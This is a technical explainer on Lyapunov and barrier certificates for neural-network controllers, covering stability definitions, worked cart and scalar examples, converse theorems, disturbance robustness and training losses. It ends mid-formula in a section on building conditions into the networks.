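# Lyapunov functions for learned controllers: what they guarantee, how they are learned, and how their repair differs from the repair of barrier functions

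## The feedback loop, stability and safety

A Lyapunov function is a scalar function of a system's state that decreases along every path the system takes, which proves that the system settles at its target. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov described the method in his 1892 thesis, and engineers began using it seriously during the Cold War for aerospace guidance. They now also use it to seek proofs about neural networks trained to control robots and vehicles, because nobody can tell from a network's weights how the machine will behave. A related tool, the barrier function, proves that a system never enters a set of unsafe states. Both tools come from control theory and share a small vocabulary.

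### The loop

The *state* x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will behave. For a cart on a straight, frictionless track, the state is its position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because a cart at rest and a cart rolling through the same point will move differently even under the same inputs.

The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. In continuous time the rule is a differential equation, x' = f(x, u), where x' is the rate of change of the state and u is the input, which is whatever the engineer can set, such as a force, a voltage or a steering angle. A *controller*, usually called a policy in machine learning, is a function π that computes the input from the current state, u = π(x). Substituting the controller into the dynamics gives x' = f(x, π(x)). This is the *closed loop*, the system and its controller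 treated as one set of dynamics. Stability and safety, as used here, are properties of the closed loop, so a proof made for one controller no longer applies if the controller changes.

Digital controllers act in separate time steps, so many papers use discrete time. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a program that proves bounds on neural networks, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the closed loop as next state = g(x), where g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Here f gives the next state rather than the state's rate of change.

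A *trajectory* is the path of states the closed loop follows from one starting state. An *equilibrium* is a state where the closed loop stays if it starts there, so x' = 0 in continuous time and g(x) = x in discrete time. Here the equilibrium is the controller's target. Authors nearly always put it at the origin. This loses no generality because, as a course text on MIT OpenCourseWare points out, a shift of coordinates moves any equilibrium there.

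The cart gives a planar system simple enough to work out by hand. Let it have unit mass, position x1 and velocity x2, and let the input be the force on it:

x1' = x2, x2' = u, with the controller u = −2 x1 − x2.

The controller pushes the cart towards the origin with a force of twice its displacement and brakes it in proportion to its speed. The closed loop is x1' = x2, x2' = −2 x1 − x2, and its only equilibrium is the origin. A cart released at rest from x1 = 1 passes through the origin after about 1.46 time units at a speed of 0.68. It overshoots to about −0.31, then turns back. Each swing reaches about 31% as far as the one before.

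### Stability and safety

An equilibrium is *stable* if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that any trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. The trajectory does not have to converge to the equilibrium. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable, even though a small push keeps it swinging slightly forever. *Asymptotic stability* requires both that the equilibrium is stable and that trajectories starting close enough to it converge to it as time goes to infinity. Convergence alone does not imply stability, because in some systems every trajectory converges to the equilibrium, but some that start very close to it first travel far away. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), the main survey of the field, also defines *exponential stability*, a stricter condition under which the distance to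 the equilibrium at time t is at most C e^(−λt) times its starting value, for some positive constants C and λ.

FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior*, a textbook's companion page, states that a linear closed loop x' = Ax, with a fixed matrix A, is asymptotically stable if and only if every eigenvalue of A has a strictly negative real part. The cart's matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−2, −1), so its eigenvalues solve λ² + λ + 2 = 0, which gives −0.5 ± 1.32i. The real part makes the motion die away like e^(−0.5t), and the imaginary part makes it oscillate with a full cycle every 4.75 time units. Because the loop is linear, it converges from every starting point in the plane.

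That result does not automatically carry over to discrete time. Suppose we simulate the cart with the crude update next state = x + h x', where h is the length of a tick. The eigenvalues become 1 + hλ, and trajectories converge only if these have absolute value below 1. For the cart, this requires h < 0.5. With the same controller and h = 1, the simulated cart swings further and further from the origin.

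Nonlinear feedback loops often converge from some starting states but not from others. Tedrake's MIT lecture notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), give the example x' = −x + x³. At x = 0.5 the rate of change is −0.375, so the state moves towards the equilibrium at the origin, whereas at x = 2 the rate is +6 and the state grows without bound. The system also has equilibria at −1 and 1, and the open interval between them is the origin's *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which trajectories converge to that equilibrium.

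Given a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, the closed loop is *safe* if no trajectory from the starting set ever enters the unsafe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define safety using a single set C. The loop is safe with respect to C if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C, a property they call forward invariance. If C contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones, the loop is also safe in the first sense. They trace the idea to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs, where safety means that "bad" things do not happen and liveness means that "good" things eventually do. Under these definitions, asymptotic stability is a liveness property.

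A system can be stable or safe without being both. Suppose a shower has an automatic valve with a target of 38 °C, and water scalds at 45 °C. One valve opens wide when the water is cold. Hot water takes a few seconds to come up the pipe, so the temperature reaches 50 °C before the valve closes partway and the water settles at 38 °C. That equilibrium can be asymptotically stable, but the shower is still unsafe from a cold start. Another valve keeps the temperature oscillating between 34 and 42 °C for as long as the water runs. This is safe, but the temperature never settles at the target. With a wall at x1 = −0.2, the cart would have the same problem as the first valve, because its run from x1 = 1 would hit the wall.

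The same split appears when people evaluate learned controllers. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for accepting or rejecting controllers bought from outside vendors. A "safe but useless" policy can avoid every safety violation by ending each run at once, while another policy may finish its tasks but routinely break the safety limits. The procedure therefore counts a run as a failure if it misses the goal or exceeds its safety budget.

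### Learned controllers and what test runs can establish

A person chose the gains in the cart's controller, the numbers −2 and −1. A *learned* controller gets its numbers from data. It is usually a neural network, a chain of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). Training adjusts the weights until the network scores well on some measure.

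In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward, and the network improves by trial and error, mostly in simulation. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (Figure, 2025) describes how the robot maker Figure trained one network to control thousands of simulated humanoids at once, each with different physical parameters, as they walked and were tripped, slipped and shoved. The company collected years of simulated experience in a few hours and then ran the network on real robots without further tuning. *Robot dog can climb stairs, navigate a forest and bound over logs* (Hughes-Castleberry, 2026) reports on a four-legged robot that first learned two gaits and was then trained with reinforcement learning to use them to adapt to its surroundings.

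The other common approach is imitation, in which the network learns to copy the outputs of a controller that already works. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first train their network to copy a linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller computed from a linear approximation of the dynamics near the equilibrium. They do this because training a controller and a Lyapunov function together from random weights often fails to converge.

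Robots trained like this can be very good, but a run of successes only puts an upper limit on their failure rate, at a chosen confidence level. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that N independent runs from randomly drawn starting states all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 10% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with N successes at 90% confidence. For 45 successful runs, that rate is just under 5%. This is the zero-failure case of the bound that GS and colleagues use, and it assumes that starting states in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the tests.

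Showing that failures are rare takes many test runs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes it still fell about once in 110,000 runs. By the formula above, showing a failure rate that low at 90% confidence would take at least about 253,000 runs without a fall, not far short of the number of training episodes. Their general rule is that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε runs. A carmaker that thinks one at-fault crash outweighs 100 million good miles would therefore have to drive at least 100 million test miles.

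Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on the failures of earlier versions of the humanoid that fell more often, then used it to choose the starting states most likely to lead to a fall. This cut the median number of episodes needed to find a fall from about 110,000 to 33. Even with this method, a search that finds no failures may have missed one.

More runs do not close the gap either, because a failure rate is an average over the starting states the tester draws. In Tedrake's system, a million runs started between −0.9 and 0.9 would all converge, and no number of further tests in that interval would reveal that the state runs off to infinity from 1.1. Training data have the same limit. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that a training loss of zero means only that the stability conditions hold at the sampled states. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026)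 makes the same point about neural controllers in general, because the samples are finite while stability has to hold over the entire domain.

A finite run can expose a safety violation such as a collision, but not a failure to converge, because a trajectory that has not converged after an hour may still do so later. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) presents a runtime monitor, a program that watches the states of a running system and flags violations. Because of this limit, the monitor can report that the system has reached an unsafe state, but never that it has failed to stabilize. For stability, it can report only that a function meant to prove stability has broken one of its conditions.

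### Certificates

Such a function of the state is called a *certificate*. If its conditions hold at every state in a region, they prove a property of every trajectory there. Each condition involves only one state at a time, so the proof doesn't require solving for trajectories.

Tedrake introduces the idea with a pendulum that has friction. There is no closed-form formula for its angle θ over time. There is one for its energy,

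E = ½ m l² θ'² − m g l cos θ,

where m is the mass, l the length and g the strength of gravity. Differentiate E, substitute the pendulum's equation of motion, and almost everything cancels: E' = −b θ'², where b > 0 measures the friction. The right-hand side needs only the current speed, and it is never positive. Since every trajectory passes through nothing but states, the energy cannot rise along any of them, from any start, at any time. One more step completes the argument. E' is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily still, at the end of a swing for instance, but the pendulum can remain still only at an equilibrium. So it comes to rest.

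Few systems with a neural network in the loop have an obvious quantity like energy, so someone has to search for a function that serves the same purpose. For stability, this is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases along trajectories of the closed loop. For safety, it is a barrier function B, which is at or above 0 on a set that trajectories cannot leave and below 0 on unsafe states.

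Proving the conditions requires a model of the dynamics, or at least reliable bounds on them. A customer who can only send states to a vendor's controller and read the replies often cannot construct a certificate, which is why GS and colleagues use statistics instead. The conditions must also hold at every state of the region, and a region contains infinitely many, so spot checks, like test runs, cannot prove that they hold everywhere. A valid certificate proves the property, but a proposed function that violates the conditions somewhere does not disprove it. The cart, for example, converges from every start even if the function proposed to prove this fails.

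## What a Lyapunov function proves

### The conditions

Write the closed loop as x' = F(x), where F(x) = f(x, π(x)), and put the equilibrium at the origin. A continuously differentiable function V is a Lyapunov function on a region around the origin if it meets three conditions there:

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state x,
- V'(x) = ∇V(x) · F(x) < 0 at every state except the origin.

The gradient ∇V contains the slope of V along each coordinate, and its dot product with F is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. In discrete time, the third condition becomes V(g(x)) < V(x), and V only has to be continuous.

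For the cart from the previous section, energy is a natural first guess. The controller's force −2 x1 acts like a spring, so the energy is x1² + ½ x2². Its rate of change is −x2², which is zero whenever the cart is momentarily at rest, so the third condition fails at those states. A cross term fixes this. The function

V = 7 x1² + 2 x1 x2 + 3 x2²

is positive everywhere except at the origin, and multiplying out gives V' = −4 (x1² + x2²).

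*Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) reproduces Lyapunov's original theorems, which separate these two cases. If V' is never positive, the equilibrium is stable. If V' is strictly negative away from the equilibrium, nearby trajectories also converge to it. The pendulum argument needed an extra step because the pendulum's energy meets only the first condition.

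### Why the conditions force convergence

We choose a level c such that the sublevel set S, the states where V(x) ≤ c, is closed, bounded and well inside the region where the conditions hold. We then consider any continuous-time trajectory that starts in S.

The trajectory stays in S because V would have to rise above c for it to leave. V keeps falling along the trajectory but cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit L ≥ 0. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay in the set of states where L ≤ V ≤ c. This set is closed and bounded and does not contain the origin, so the continuous function V' has a largest value −m < 0 on it. V would then fall by at least m per unit of time and drop below zero after time c/m, which is impossible, so L = 0.

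We still have to show that the state itself goes to the origin. For any distance ε > 0, V has a smallest value v among the states of S that are at least ε from the origin, and v is positive. Once V drops below v, the trajectory is within ε of the origin and stays there. This also gives stability, because V is continuous and zero at the origin, so every trajectory that starts close enough to the origin has V < v from the start and stays within ε. The discrete-time proof is the same, with the smallest drop per step in place of m, but it also requires that no step jumps out of the region.

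The last step requires V to be positive, because otherwise V can fall while the state moves away from the target. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) gives the example V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5, which satisfies an adapted version of the decrease condition although it has a local maximum at the equilibrium. Under the unstable dynamics x' = x, this V falls from almost 3.2 to 0 as the state moves from near the origin to 2.

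### How fast V falls

The basic conditions guarantee convergence but don't bound how long it takes. Many papers therefore use the stronger condition V' ≤ −κV for some constant κ > 0. This implies V(t) ≤ e^(−κt) V(0), so V drops from a level c to a lower level c1 within time ln(c/c1)/κ. The discrete version, which Li and colleagues use in their tutorial, is V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^k times its starting value.

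Converting a decay rate for V into one for the state requires bounds on V. In a lecture at Arizona State University, Peet assumes that V lies between β|x|² and α|x|² and falls at a rate of at least γ|x|². Then κ = γ/α, and the distance to the equilibrium is at most √(α/β) e^(−κt/2) times its starting value, which means the equilibrium is exponentially stable. For the cart, β = 2.76, α = 7.24 and γ = 4, so κ = 0.55 and the distance is at most 1.62 e^(−0.28t) times its starting value. The true motion decays like e^(−0.5t). The bound is correct but loose, which is typical because the certified rate depends on the choice of V as well as on the loop.

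The rate is also a safety margin. If V barely falls, a very small disturbance can break the loop's guarantee. κ measures how large a disturbance can be before the proof fails, as shown below.

### Why decrease on a box is not enough

A program usually checks the decrease condition over a box, a range of values for each state variable. Suppose it has checked the cart's V on the box where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, and we know nothing about the controller outside. A cart that starts at x1 = 0.9 with velocity 1 crosses x1 = 1 after about 0.12 time units, even though the decrease condition holds at every state up to the exit and V falls from 10.5 to 9.7. Outside the box, a neural controller might push the cart the wrong way, and the check would not have caught it.

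The simplest remedy is to claim only a sublevel set that fits inside the box. The smallest value of the cart's V on the edge of the box is 20/7, or about 2.86. Any trajectory that starts in the box with V below this number would have to raise V to reach the edge, so it stays inside. The proof above then applies, and the set is a certified part of the region of attraction. It is an ellipse that covers about half of the box, while the true region of attraction is the whole plane.

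A less restrictive remedy lets the certified set touch the edge of the box, provided that the closed loop points inward there. On the top edge, where x2 = 1, the velocity changes at the rate −2 x1 − 1. This rate is negative wherever x1 > −0.5, so the motion there points back into the box. The lowest value of V on the parts of the edge where the motion points outward is 3.75, so every level below 3.75 is safe, and the certified set grows to about 62% of the box. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) states the general condition for continuous time: F must have a negative component along the outward normal wherever the certified set meets the edge.

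Discrete time needs a different argument, because a single step can jump over the edge of the checked box without landing on it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli surround this box with a larger one that contains every state the closed loop can reach from the checked box in one step. Let c* be the smallest value of V in the margin between the two boxes. A state in the checked box with V < c* moves to a state with lower V, so it cannot land in the margin. It also cannot leave the larger box in one step, so it stays in the checked box. This argument certifies only the part of the sublevel set {V < c*} inside the checked box, since a neural V could also be below c* outside the larger box.

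Li and colleagues include the requirement in the check, which tests that at every state in the box, either V is at or above the chosen level, or V falls at the required rate and the next state is still in the box. The designer also doesn't have to prove that V decreases over the entire box, which is often impossible even when the certificate is good, because the corners of the box may lie outside the region of attraction.

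Like decrease on a box, decrease of V at states outside the certified set does not prove that trajectories from those states converge, because they may reach a state where V rises. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, a controller holds an iron ball at a chosen height. The set of states where its V decreases is larger than any certified sublevel set, and the paper takes this as an indication that the true region of attraction is larger too, which may well be right.

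### The scalar example

Tedrake's system x' = −x + x³ is simple enough to compare the certificate with the truth. Take V = x². Then

V' = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1. The sublevel set at level c is the interval from −√c to √c. For every c below 1 this interval lies strictly between the two other equilibria, so the theorem certifies it. At c = 1 the argument breaks down, since V' = 0 at x = 1 and x = −1, where the system stays put. (Beyond them V rises, for instance at x = 1.2.) Taken together, the certified intervals fill the whole of (−1, 1), which is exactly the region of attraction.

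The guaranteed rate depends on how much of this region the certificate covers. On the set where x² ≤ c, the factor 1 − x² is at least 1 − c, so κ = 2(1 − c). Covering |x| ≤ 0.9 gives κ = 0.38, which guarantees that a trajectory starting at 0.9 reaches 0.1 within 11.6 time units, though it actually takes 3.0. Covering only |x| ≤ 0.5 raises κ to 1.5. Enlarging the certified region lowers the certified rate, and in this example the rate approaches zero as the region approaches its full size.

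### Leaving out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V' is zero, and close to it V' is too small for numerical checks to distinguish from zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, like many others, therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the origin from verification. They note that verification with this exclusion can still give practical stability under extra assumptions, but does not establish asymptotic stability.

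Li and colleagues (2025) work out what can still be proved when the decrease condition is checked only in the shell where V lies between two levels c1 < c2, along with inward flow at the edge of the box. On the shell, V falls at some minimum rate m, so every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c2 reaches the inner set, where V ≤ c1, within time (c2 − c1)/m. It can never leave that set, because V would have to increase in the shell. This is why it is better to exclude a sublevel set from the check than a small box or ball, which a trajectory can enter on one side and leave on the other with a higher V.

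The check does not determine how the system behaves inside the inner set. Consider x' = 0.01x − x³ with V = x². Then V' = 2x²(0.01 − x²), which is negative whenever |x| > 0.1, so a check that leaves out |x| ≤ 0.11 passes everywhere else. Yet the origin is unstable, and every trajectory that starts elsewhere settles at 0.1 or −0.1. This may not matter for a robot arm with a tolerance of a centimetre, but it is not convergence to the origin. Li and colleagues remark in their tutorial that a small inner set "essentially" makes the outer set part of the region of attraction, which is looser than the theorem they prove.

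If V meets all three conditions, the origin must be an equilibrium, because V would rise along any trajectory that left it. A check that leaves out a neighbourhood of the origin does not guarantee this. Li and colleagues (2025) report that two earlier methods for learning controllers mishandled the controller's output at the origin, so the origin was not an equilibrium of the closed loop and the claimed convergence was unsound.

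The same theorem applies to a very thin shell, but it then proves less. For a model of a quadrotor with six state variables, Li and colleagues could formally verify only the band between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. This proves that a quadrotor that starts with V ≤ 0.2 stays in that region, but not that it approaches the target.

Proving full convergence requires a separate argument near the origin. The iron-ball paper uses the linear approximation of the closed loop there, whose eigenvalues all have real parts of −7.48 or less. Negative real parts prove that trajectories starting in some neighbourhood of the origin converge, but they don't show whether that neighbourhood covers the whole excluded set, as it must. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this by bounding how far the true dynamics depart from their leading behaviour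 in the inner neighbourhood, and uses a solver to check the shell outside it. In the scalar example, the linear part contributes −2x² to V' and the cubic part adds 2x⁴. Within distance r of the origin, the second term is at most r² times the size of the first, so for any r below 1, V' is negative everywhere in that region except at the origin.

### Does a Lyapunov function always exist?

Lyapunov proved that a linear loop x' = Ax has a Lyapunov function whenever the origin is asymptotically stable. For any symmetric positive definite matrix Q, which means that xᵀQx > 0 for every x ≠ 0, the equation AᵀP + PA = −Q has a positive definite solution P if and only if the origin is asymptotically stable. Then V = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function with V' = −xᵀQx. The cart's V comes from this equation, with Q equal to 4 times the identity matrix.

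For nonlinear systems the question stayed open for decades. In 1949 José Luis Massera proved that an asymptotically stable equilibrium has a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function if the dynamics do not depend on time, or depend on it periodically. The proof, as Kellett recounts it, builds V from the trajectories themselves:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(t, x)|) dt,

where φ(t, x) is the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x, and α is a suitable increasing function. One can read V as the total cost still to be paid on the way to the equilibrium. As the state moves along its trajectory it pays off part of the cost, so V falls at the rate α(|x|).

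In the scalar example, with α(r) = r², the integral is V = −½ ln(1 − x²), and V' = −x². V tends to infinity as x approaches 1 or −1, the ends of the region of attraction.

Two papers strengthened the result in 1956. Kurzweil's *On the inversion of Ljapunov's second theorem on stability of motion* and a paper Massera submitted eight weeks later each showed that V can be infinitely differentiable even if the dynamics are only continuous. Kurzweil's version covers the whole region of attraction and does not require each starting state to have a unique trajectory. Needing only continuous dynamics is convenient for learned controllers, because a ReLU network is continuous but has kinks.

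So if a learned controller makes its target asymptotically stable, a smooth Lyapunov function for it exists, even if every search for one fails. The theorem is less helpful for finding that function. Massera's formula requires the trajectory from every state for all time, and the reason for using a Lyapunov function was to avoid computing those trajectories. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that V will be a quadratic or a network of any particular size. Kellett compares the theorem's role to that of Shannon's channel coding theorem, which proved that good codes exist without providing any, but gave engineers a standard to aim for.

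Zubov's theorem identifies the exact region of attraction. If a function W rises from 0 at the origin to 1 at the boundary of a set A and satisfies W' = −Ψ(x)(1 − W), where Ψ is positive except at the origin, then A is the entire region of attraction. In the scalar example, x² satisfies this equation with Ψ = 2x², which is why such a simple V covered the whole interval. Finding W normally requires solving a partial differential equation, although Ψ can be chosen to make this easier.

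Kellett notes that plain stability of an equilibrium does not guarantee a time-independent Lyapunov function, even when the system itself is time-independent.

### Control Lyapunov functions

So far the controller has been fixed. A *control Lyapunov function* is a V for a system whose controller is still to be chosen: at every state other than the origin, there must be at least one input that makes V fall. For the cart with a free force u, the same V as before gives

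V' = 14 x1 x2 + 2 x2² + (2 x1 + 6 x2) u.

A large enough force in the right direction makes V' negative wherever 2 x1 + 6 x2 is not zero. Where it is zero, x1 = −3 x2 and the force has no effect on V', but V' is −40 x2², which is already negative. So V is a control Lyapunov function for the cart.

Artstein's theorem applies to systems in which the input enters linearly, as it does here. Such a system has a differentiable control Lyapunov function if and only if it can be stabilized by a controller that is locally Lipschitz (without jumps or infinitely steep slopes), except perhaps at the origin. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives an explicit formula for such a controller. With one input, write V' = a + bu and set u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b, or u = 0 where b = 0. Substituting gives V' = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative. For the cart at rest at x1 = 1, a = 0 and b = 2, so the formula gives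 a force of −2, the same as the original controller's.

Some systems have no such function. A shopping cart can be steered to any position and heading, but it cannot slide sideways, and Sontag shows that no continuous controller can stabilize it at a chosen position and heading. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot be trained to stabilize the cart there.

### Disturbances and model error

Everything above is a statement about the equations x' = F(x). The real machine also feels wind, friction and whatever else the model left out. Suppose it follows x' = F(x) + d, where the disturbance d can vary over time but never exceeds ε in size. The rate of change of V gains an extra term:

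V' ≤ ∇V · F + |∇V| ε.

The first term can outweigh the second far from the equilibrium, but near the equilibrium it goes to zero faster than the second, so V can rise and convergence is lost.

In the scalar example with |d| ≤ 0.1, V = x² is certain to fall only where |x| − |x|³ > 0.1, which is between |x| = 0.101 and |x| = 0.945. The set of certified starting states therefore shrinks from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.945, and trajectories from that set are sure to approach the interval |x| ≤ 0.102, but not the origin. If the bound on |d| is above 0.385, V is not certain to fall anywhere. With a constant disturbance of 0.4, every trajectory that starts between −1 and 1 goes to infinity.

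Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build the extra term into the decrease condition and require the condition to hold at every state at least μ from the origin. They prove that trajectories cannot leave a sublevel set that contains the ball of radius μ. They also prove an *ultimate bound*, meaning that after some finite time the state stays within a fixed distance of the origin. That distance is generally larger than μ because the final sublevel set must contain the whole ball and may extend beyond it. For the cart's V, the distance is 1.62 μ.

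The rate κ determines how much disturbance a sublevel set can withstand. In the discrete-time theorem of Li and colleagues, the disturbance adds at most ν to V at each step, so V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν. If V(x) ≤ ρ and ν ≤ κρ, V is still at most ρ after the step. Over many steps, V settles to at most ν/κ, so halving κ doubles this bound.

Model error enters the calculation in the same way, with d as the difference between the true dynamics and the model. If this error shrinks in proportion to the distance from the target, the system can still converge fully to the target. For the cart, V' = −4|x|² and |∇V| is at most 14.5|x|, so the proof tolerates any error in the dynamics smaller than 0.27|x|. An error that does not vanish at the target can prevent full convergence. On a slightly sloping track, for example, gravity adds a constant force, and the cart comes to rest near the origin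 instead of at it. In both cases, someone has to supply a bound on the error that holds throughout the region, and the guarantee depends on that bound being correct.

### Sampled control and noisy estimates

A digital controller measures the state, computes an input and holds it until the next measurement. Between measurements the input is out of date, so V' < 0 for the continuous closed loop no longer guarantees convergence. Suppose the cart's controller updates once per time unit and the cart starts at rest at x1 = 1. The controller applies a force of −2 for the whole first interval, and the cart reaches the origin with velocity −2. The controller then applies +2, which brings the cart to rest at x1 = −1. The same motion then repeats in reverse, so the cart swings between 1 and −1 forever, even though its continuous-time certificate holds over the entire plane. The cart converges to the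 origin if the update interval is any shorter than one time unit.

This failure occurs in the real sampled loop. The earlier simulation, which needed h < 0.5, diverged partly because it also approximated the motion between ticks. A designer can avoid the problem by certifying the discrete-time loop, including the held input. Sontag gives a more general guarantee: if the system can be steered to the origin, there is a controller that brings every state within a chosen distance K of the origin to within a chosen ε of it, provided the controller samples fast enough. The required sampling rate depends on both K and ε.

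Measurement noise has a similar effect to a disturbance. If a continuous controller receives x + e instead of x and e is small, its output changes only slightly, so V still falls wherever it was falling by a clear margin. If the errors in the cart's measured position and velocity are each at most 0.01, the force is off by at most 0.03, and V falls at every state more than 0.047 from the origin. Multiplying by 1.62 gives an ultimate bound of about 0.08, several times the measurement error.

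Discontinuous controllers can do much worse. Sontag describes one that moves the state clockwise around a circle if it is to the right of the top and anticlockwise if it is to the left, so that it always moves down towards the target at the bottom. Near the top, a tiny measurement error can make the state appear to be on the wrong side, and the controller then drives it back up. If such errors keep occurring, the state can chatter around the top indefinitely. Sontag reports that, when the controller samples arbitrarily fast, some controller can withstand small errors in both measurements and inputs if and only if the system has a continuously differentiable control Lyapunov function.

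## Learning a controller and its Lyapunov function

So far V has come from a formula or a good guess. When the controller is a neural network, engineers usually make V a network too and train the two together. Training can reduce every penalty to zero without producing a valid certificate, so engineers put much of their effort into choosing a loss and a form of V that prevent this.

### A loss with one term per condition

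Training minimises a number called the *loss*. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PolarNet*, give the standard loss for this problem, which adds up one penalty per condition:

- V(0)², which is positive unless V is zero at the equilibrium,
- the average of max(0, −V(x)) over sampled states, which is positive if V is negative at any of them,
- the average of max(0, V'(x)) over the same states, which is positive if V rises at any of them.

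In practice each term has its own weight. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* that these weights are very hard to tune because V has to meet all the conditions at once.

The decrease term is the one that trains the controller. Since V' = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)), it depends on V's weights through the gradient ∇V and on the controller's weights through the input. By the chain rule, changing a controller weight w changes V' at the rate

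∂V'/∂w = ∇V · (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂w).

At a state where V increases along the motion, a training step therefore reshapes V so that it increases more slowly along the current motion, and also changes the input so that the motion turns toward lower values of V. Changing the input this way requires a differentiable model of the dynamics.

The cart shows both effects. Training starts with V = 7 x1² + 2 x1 x2 + 3 x2² and the controller u = −k1 x1 − k2 x2, with both gains at zero. At the state (1, 1), V' = 16 − 8 k1 − 8 k2, so V initially rises at a rate of 16. If we hold V fixed, a gradient step of size 0.1 raises both gains to 0.8 and cuts V' to 3.2. A second step raises them to 1.6 and cuts V' to −9.6, so the penalty drops to zero. If we train V too, the first step also lowers the coefficient of x1² from 7 to 6.8 and that of x1 x2 from 2 to 1.9.

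Random samples often miss the worst states, so most methods also search for states that break a condition and add them to the training data. A later section describes this loop.

### Training V for a fixed controller

If a controller is already in use, its weights stay fixed and training changes only V. One advantage is that V' is linear in V when the dynamics are fixed, so the average of two Lyapunov functions is also a Lyapunov function. When the controller can change too, V' contains the product of ∇V and the controller's output, and the average of two valid pairs of controller and Lyapunov function may not be valid.

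However, a fixed controller may not stabilise the region we care about, and then training cannot find a V that certifies the controller on that region. Joint training can change the controller until a certificate exists, but the certificate applies only to the new controller.

*The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) takes the controller as given and uses a neural network to learn the region of attraction of a simulated pendulum. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) trains a simple linear controller together with a neural network for V. Later methods handle larger systems.

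Many of these later methods mix the two approaches. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train their controller to copy a classical one, then freeze it for 500 rounds while V takes a reasonable shape, and then train both. Li and colleagues (2025) train both from the start but block some of the gradients. One loss term fits V while treating the controller's output as a constant, and another adjusts the controller to make V fall faster while treating the slope of V as a constant.

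### How the loss can reach zero without a certificate

Suppose V = 0 everywhere. Then V(0)² = 0, V is never negative, and V never rises, so the standard loss is zero even if the controller pushes the cart away from the origin.

Training also tends to move towards this solution, because halving V everywhere halves V' and the penalty for increases in V, without improving the controller. The cart's training step partly did this when it lowered the coefficients of V. Requiring a decay rate doesn't prevent this, because V = 0 satisfies V' ≤ −κV.

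The remedy is a positive lower bound. For networks that could otherwise go flat, Ledesma Martin and Pauli replace the positivity term with

β max(0, m · min(|x|, r) − V(x)),

where β, m and r are positive constants. To avoid the penalty, V has to be at least m|x| near the origin and at least mr further out. With m = 0.1 and r = 1, the flat solution now costs 0.1β at every state at distance 1 or more.

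The loss can also require V to fall by a fixed amount δ at each step, which is impossible if V is zero everywhere. But near the equilibrium, any valid V is smaller than δ and cannot fall by that much, so samples there add to the loss even when V is a good certificate.

A different collapse can occur when the loss requires V to decrease along trajectories only where V is below some level c. Training can then satisfy the condition by raising V above c almost everywhere, which shrinks the certified set to almost nothing. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) prevent this by choosing states that they want inside the certified set and penalising V/c − 1 at any of those states where it is positive. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) instead draw states at random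 and add a penalty only while too few of them lie inside the set.

Even when V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, training can produce a controller that fails to bring some states to the origin. Since V' = ∇V · F, V cannot fall at a state where ∇V = 0. A valid V therefore has no peaks, valleys or saddle points except the valley at the origin. Zhong and colleagues give the example V = x² + sin²(πx), which has a peak at P ≈ 0.56 and a second valley at Q ≈ 0.90. The decrease term trains the controller to lower V, whatever shape V has. If the result is the closed loop x' = −x(x − P)(x − Q), V never rises between 0 and 1, so the loss on that interval is zero. Yet every trajectory that starts between P and 1 settles at Q.

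Requiring a margin of decrease would penalise states near P and Q, and a search for bad states might find those states. Zhong and colleagues argue that these measures make the problem less likely but don't eliminate it.

### Building conditions into the networks

Many methods choose a form of V that meets some of the conditions whatever the weights are. Yang and colleagues use

V(x) = |N(x) − N(0)| + |(εI + RᵀR)x|₁,

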